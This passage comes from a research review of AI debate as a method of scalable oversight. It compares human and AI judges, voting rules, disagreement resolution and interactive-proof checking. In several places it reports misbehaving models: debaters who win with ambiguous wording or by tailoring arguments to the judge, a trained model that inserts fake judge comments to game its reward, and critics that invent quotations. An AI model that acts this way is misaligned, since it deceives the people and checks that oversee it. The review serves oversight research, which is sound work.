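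Even a capable opponent can find it difficult to expose a trick. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes OpenAI experiments with human debaters in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. A debater might use a word in one sense to make a claim sound true and in another to defend it. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which cannot adjust its answers to suit what came later. Human debaters cannot forget the rest of a debate, so experiments with people can only approximate this.

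### Do AI models argue worse for views they reject?

The defence would be stronger if honest debaters had a natural advantage. Carro and colleagues (2025) looked for one by testing whether AI models argue better for positions they already favour. They point out that lying means defending something one believes to be false. A debater assigned to a wrong answer may believe it, and would then not face the supposed difficulty of lying.

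The researchers first asked four models for their views on 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. They treated these consistent answers as beliefs, though they acknowledge that this is a weak measure. The models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it.

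All four models won more often when defending their own view. The researchers interpret this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it tended to choose the same answer to a question regardless of who argued for it. When both debaters wrote at the same time, about 84% of its verdicts on a typical question agreed. If the judge shared many of the debaters' views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, even if they argued equally well for both sides. Some positions may also be easier to defend.

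A different AI model, GPT-5-chat, usually rated a debater's arguments against its own view as clearer and more relevant than its arguments for that view, and found that they tended to cite more evidence. It compared the arguments without seeing the whole debate. If lay judges have similar preferences, they could favour a debater who is arguing against its own view. The study could not test whether this makes verdicts less accurate, because it had no human judges and its questions had no correct answers.

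When the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead. Most experimenters prevent this by assigning sides, but a debater with information about the judge's beliefs can still tailor its arguments to them.

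## Combining judges, guiding them, or replacing them with AI

If individual lay judges make too many mistakes, developers can ask several people about the same debate, give each person less to check, or hand the judging to an AI model. Researchers have tried group verdicts with a few hundred people, but nobody seems to have tested the main 2026 proposals for making checking easier on people. Researchers have far more data on AI judges, but the models' scores are hard to compare with people's because the models often know the answers before they read a debate.

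### Majority votes

Suppose three people read the same debate, and each independently has a probability $p$ of picking the right answer. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Its accuracy is therefore

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.61$, close to people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates about unfamiliar science, this gives $1.116 - 0.454 = 0.66$. Adding two judges raises accuracy by about five percentage points. Voting makes no difference at $p = 0.5$ and lowers accuracy when $p$ is below that. If each judge is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time.

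A simple majority vote counts a hunch as much as a firm conviction. Confidence-weighted voting adds up the stated confidence on each side, so one judge at 95 out of 100 outvotes two at 40 and 45. This helps if confident judges are right more often.

Carro and colleagues simulated group votes using verdicts they had already collected. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out what each group would have decided.

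| Rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people. But it was right for only two more groups than a simple majority vote, so the weights may not have helped. With 72 groups, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 75%.

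The gain of 19 points also makes voting look more useful than it was. Individual members gained 13 points from reading the debates, and the formula exaggerates a change that crosses 50%. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, majority accuracy rises from 43% to 62%, partly because voting lowered the starting score. Final scores are a fairer comparison. Across the three experiments that supplied the group members, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. At that level of individual accuracy, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 62.8%, almost exactly what the majorities achieved.

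### Errors that judges share

The formula fails if judges make systematic errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same debates. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on half of the debates, but only 42% of the time on the other half, where the side defending the false answer has found an effective trick. Their average accuracy is 61%. Majorities of three are right about 90% of the time on the easy half and 38% on the hard half, for an average of 64%. A very large jury would get every easy debate right and every hard one wrong, so it would score 50%, which is worse than a single judge.

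Human groups were right less often when most members shared a misconception about the topic. After the debate, the simple majority was right in 30 of 36 groups where most members held a true general belief about the topic, compared with 15 of 36 where most held a false one. Voudouris has proposed that juries with more varied members might make fewer shared errors, but Carro and colleagues did not test voting by deliberately varied groups of people.

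### Talking it over

Discussion could help more than voting, because one person who spots the decisive point can explain it to the others. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, give a verdict, and then discuss it by text in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

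Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models assigned to opposite sides. They weren't told they were talking to AI. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people, and their confidence from 71 to 76. In both experiments, discussion made people more confident in their verdicts without clearly making them more accurate, much as a single consultant had.

Panels of AI judges suggest that discussion can go wrong when judges in the minority give in to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. Copies with the right answer changed their answers at least as readily as those with the wrong one. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. However, discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models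 and personas, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. It's unclear how far these results apply to people, whose discussions left their accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A developer can also collect single verdicts and discard those given with low confidence. In Carro and colleagues' debates, a confidence threshold of 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 added one more percentage point but discarded almost three-quarters of the cases. About 60 verdicts remained, so their true accuracy could plausibly lie between 63% and 84%.

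At the stricter threshold, each usable verdict requires about 3.6 judgments, slightly more than a vote of three, and accuracy is 12 points higher than with a simple majority. But filtering leaves some debates without the answer a vote would give. These are probably the harder ones, and oversight may matter most when everyone is unsure.

Filtering also depends on judges' confidence being related to their accuracy, which it was not in the detective-story debates. If debaters received rewards only from confident verdicts, they would have a reason to make judges confident, whether or not the judges were right.

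### Narrowing a disagreement to its crux

Instead of collecting more verdicts, developers could make each one easier to give. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow from mediation, where a third party helps two people find out what they actually disagree about. Their method works as follows:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each writes an argument.
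2. Each adviser reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise, inference or smaller question on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each revises its confidence in light of the crux, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They exchange new arguments until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and answers the question. If the advisers still disagree, the judge should at least have a smaller point to settle.

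Debate rules out the third step, because each debater has to defend the same answer to the end.

The researchers tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level, on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The main judges were two weak AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, and no people took part.

| What produced the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
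| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points. Debate did badly, given that choosing one of the two advisers' answers at random would have scored 50%. The lead was 21 points with one pair of advisers and four with the other. With the second pair, the judges did best when they read separate arguments with no exchange.

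It is doubtful that the method made judging easier, because the judges had few disputes to settle. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers eventually agreed on 607 questions, and the judge gave their shared answer to 605 of them. Only 12 disputes remained open. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often two AI models persuade each other of the right answer, and barely tests whether a weak judge can settle a crux. The judge would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer, although a developer may not know which adviser is stronger.

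Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, and argue that dishonest models would undermine debate just as much as disagreement resolution. But debate seems to offer more protection, because it rewards an honest opponent for exposing a lie. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest adviser may persuade the honest one, and the judge then sees two advisers who agree. The researchers call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that people may rely too much on such agreement.

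### Checking a claim piece by piece

Zhang and colleagues also want to give the judge something small to check, but without assuming that the AI is honest or the judge is careful. They adapt the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover until the evidence is strong enough. Their version gives the human checker an explicit error rate, whereas the standard theory assumes that the checker makes no errors.

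In their running example, an organiser checks the claim that an AI-written conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.

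If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random draw finds a broken one with a probability of at least $1/J$. Let $c$ be the chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A bad schedule then survives a round with a probability of at most $1 - c/J$, whatever the AI says. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below $\delta$, the organiser needs enough rounds $n$ that

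$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{J}\right)^n \le \delta.$$

With 100 requirements, a 90% chance of doing each check correctly and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 332 rounds. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker, since that takes 200 checks.

Human error can also lead the organiser to reject a correct schedule. In the worst case, every mistake makes the organiser see a conflict that isn't there, so a correct schedule passes only if all $n$ checks go right. The probability of this is $c^n$, which is practically zero when $c = 0.9$ and $n = 332$. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail, so there may be no number of checks that reliably rejects false claims and accepts true ones.

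The method works better when a single quick check has a good chance of exposing an error. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices). One test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers, and an incorrect product fails at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so they might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five of the quick tests lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of correct products. But the researchers assumed the human error rates, and if redoing the multiplication were somewhat easier than they supposed, it would also meet their targets.

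Their simulations used AI models in both roles, and they say no one has tested whether people can reliably perform such checks. The AI checkers also asked questions freely instead of making the random checks the theory requires. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198 answers that a stronger model had deliberately got wrong, and 18 of 198 when the stronger model had been told its checker was weaker. On a harder exam with no deliberate deception, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong first answers and 25% of right ones.

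Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they varied widely in how they rated individual steps, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### How few checks a debate needs in theory

The organiser needs hundreds of random checks because nobody tells them where to look. An opponent who has found the overlap between Lee's sessions can point to it, so the organiser has to check only one requirement.

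Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how large this saving can be. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict. Their main technique has Alice write down the result of every step in a calculation. Bob then names one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it, and the two values that went into it. If the calculation has $m$ steps, the judge reads

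$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. More generally, the researchers prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Their own illustration is that a question of a million bits needs around 20.

Most of the 20 bits only identify the step Bob has named, and the judge makes one elementary comparison rather than 20 verdicts. The theory assumes that the judge never gets this comparison wrong, that the debaters have unlimited ability, and that every step is written down in a form the judge can check. An argument about whether a drug is safe rarely comes in that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few checks.

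Resting the verdict on one check that Bob chooses also has a drawback, because a dishonest Bob will choose a correct step that the judge is likely to misread. Random checks are wasteful, but they don't let anyone choose which step the judge sees.

Other theoretical work counts whole human judgments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) model the person as an oracle, which answers any question put to it, and aim for protocols that consult it rarely. In these models, the person's answers are part of what defines the right verdict. That is reasonable for questions about people's values, but for factual questions it assumes that people don't make the errors lay judges keep making in experiments.

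### AI judges that already know the answer

AI judges look better than people on final scores. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, AI models that adopted personas with mainstream or sceptical views were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

But an AI judge can score well without using the debate. If each question has two possible answers, a model that learned 80% of the answers in training and guesses the rest will be right about 90% of the time without reading the debate. The facts behind claims about COVID-19 or supersonic aircraft are widely published, so the models have probably seen many of them. For oversight, developers need to know how a judge performs on questions it can't already answer, and they can't learn much about that from a high score on familiar facts.

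Comparing each judge's accuracy before and after the debate is more informative. Carro and colleagues did this with eight AI models, using the same science questions they gave to people.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
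| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People, all three groups | 48.5% | 58.6% |

After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was 20 points more accurate than the human judges but less accurate than it had been before reading them. Among the AI models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically clear. The three small models at the bottom of the list were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

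The models' existing knowledge left little room for improvement, so the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Accuracy among people who really held false beliefs had risen from 20% to 44%. The models' results may reflect how they follow instructions more than how they judge, because the researchers told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

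### Does the debater know something the judge doesn't?

Earlier work on AI judges suggests that the effect of debate depends mainly on the gap in knowledge or ability between judge and debaters. In the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate helped AI judges that could not see the text being debated. When the judge and debaters had the same material, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

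Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate between models with no special training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage, debate had no effect.

This condition makes sense because a critic that can't detect an error can't point it out. It could also explain why people gained from Claude Opus 4.5's debates while most AI judges did not. The debater had far more knowledge of mirror molecules or fusion reactors than the people did. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest this explanation, because they never varied the knowledge gap while keeping the judge the same.

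### Training against an AI judge

The experiments above tested models without further training. Debate is meant as a training method, and its benefits may appear only after a model has trained long enough to learn how to fool the judge.

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment, for example, a model trained without a critic learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

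With a critic, this trick did not take hold. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

Two points is a small gain. It probably matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training in time.

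The team told the critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded them when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training they rarely admitted that a solution was correct. Many of their objections pointed to real flaws, such as a skipped step, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the team weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply made the weakened judge more reliable, even though by then both sides were writing in capital letters and making accusations.

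In a further test, the team rewarded a critic for being right instead of for attacking. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. A debater who knows the truth may therefore fail to convince the judge, and better debaters won't help much if the judge is the limiting factor.

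Other results are less favourable. In a similar experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They used a word limit for this, but it leaves critics less room to explain a subtle error.

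### What developers still need people to judge

An AI judge can supply the millions of verdicts needed for training, but someone has to check whether they are good. Kenton and colleagues could see when their judge failed because every mathematics problem had a known answer. They hope to move on to tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Human experts with enough time could provide reference answers for research questions, but for trade-offs between values, people need to specify what the AI judge should aim for.

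An AI judge from the same model family as the debaters may also share their blind spots. In the mathematics experiment, the judge and debaters were all Gemini models. People make mistakes too, but probably different ones, so comparing a sample of the AI judge's verdicts with human verdicts could reveal errors that a second AI judge would miss.

Auditing an AI judge takes far fewer human judgments than training does, but those judgments have to be more accurate. Suppose an AI judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 65% during training, and a human auditor checks a sample of its verdicts. If the auditor is right 61% of the time and errs independently of the AI judge, the two will agree on 55.5% of verdicts at the start and 53.3% at the end. The ten-point drop in accuracy would lower agreement by only about two points, which the auditor could easily miss. An auditor who was right 90% of the time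 would see agreement fall by eight points, and would need less than a tenth as many cases to detect the problem.
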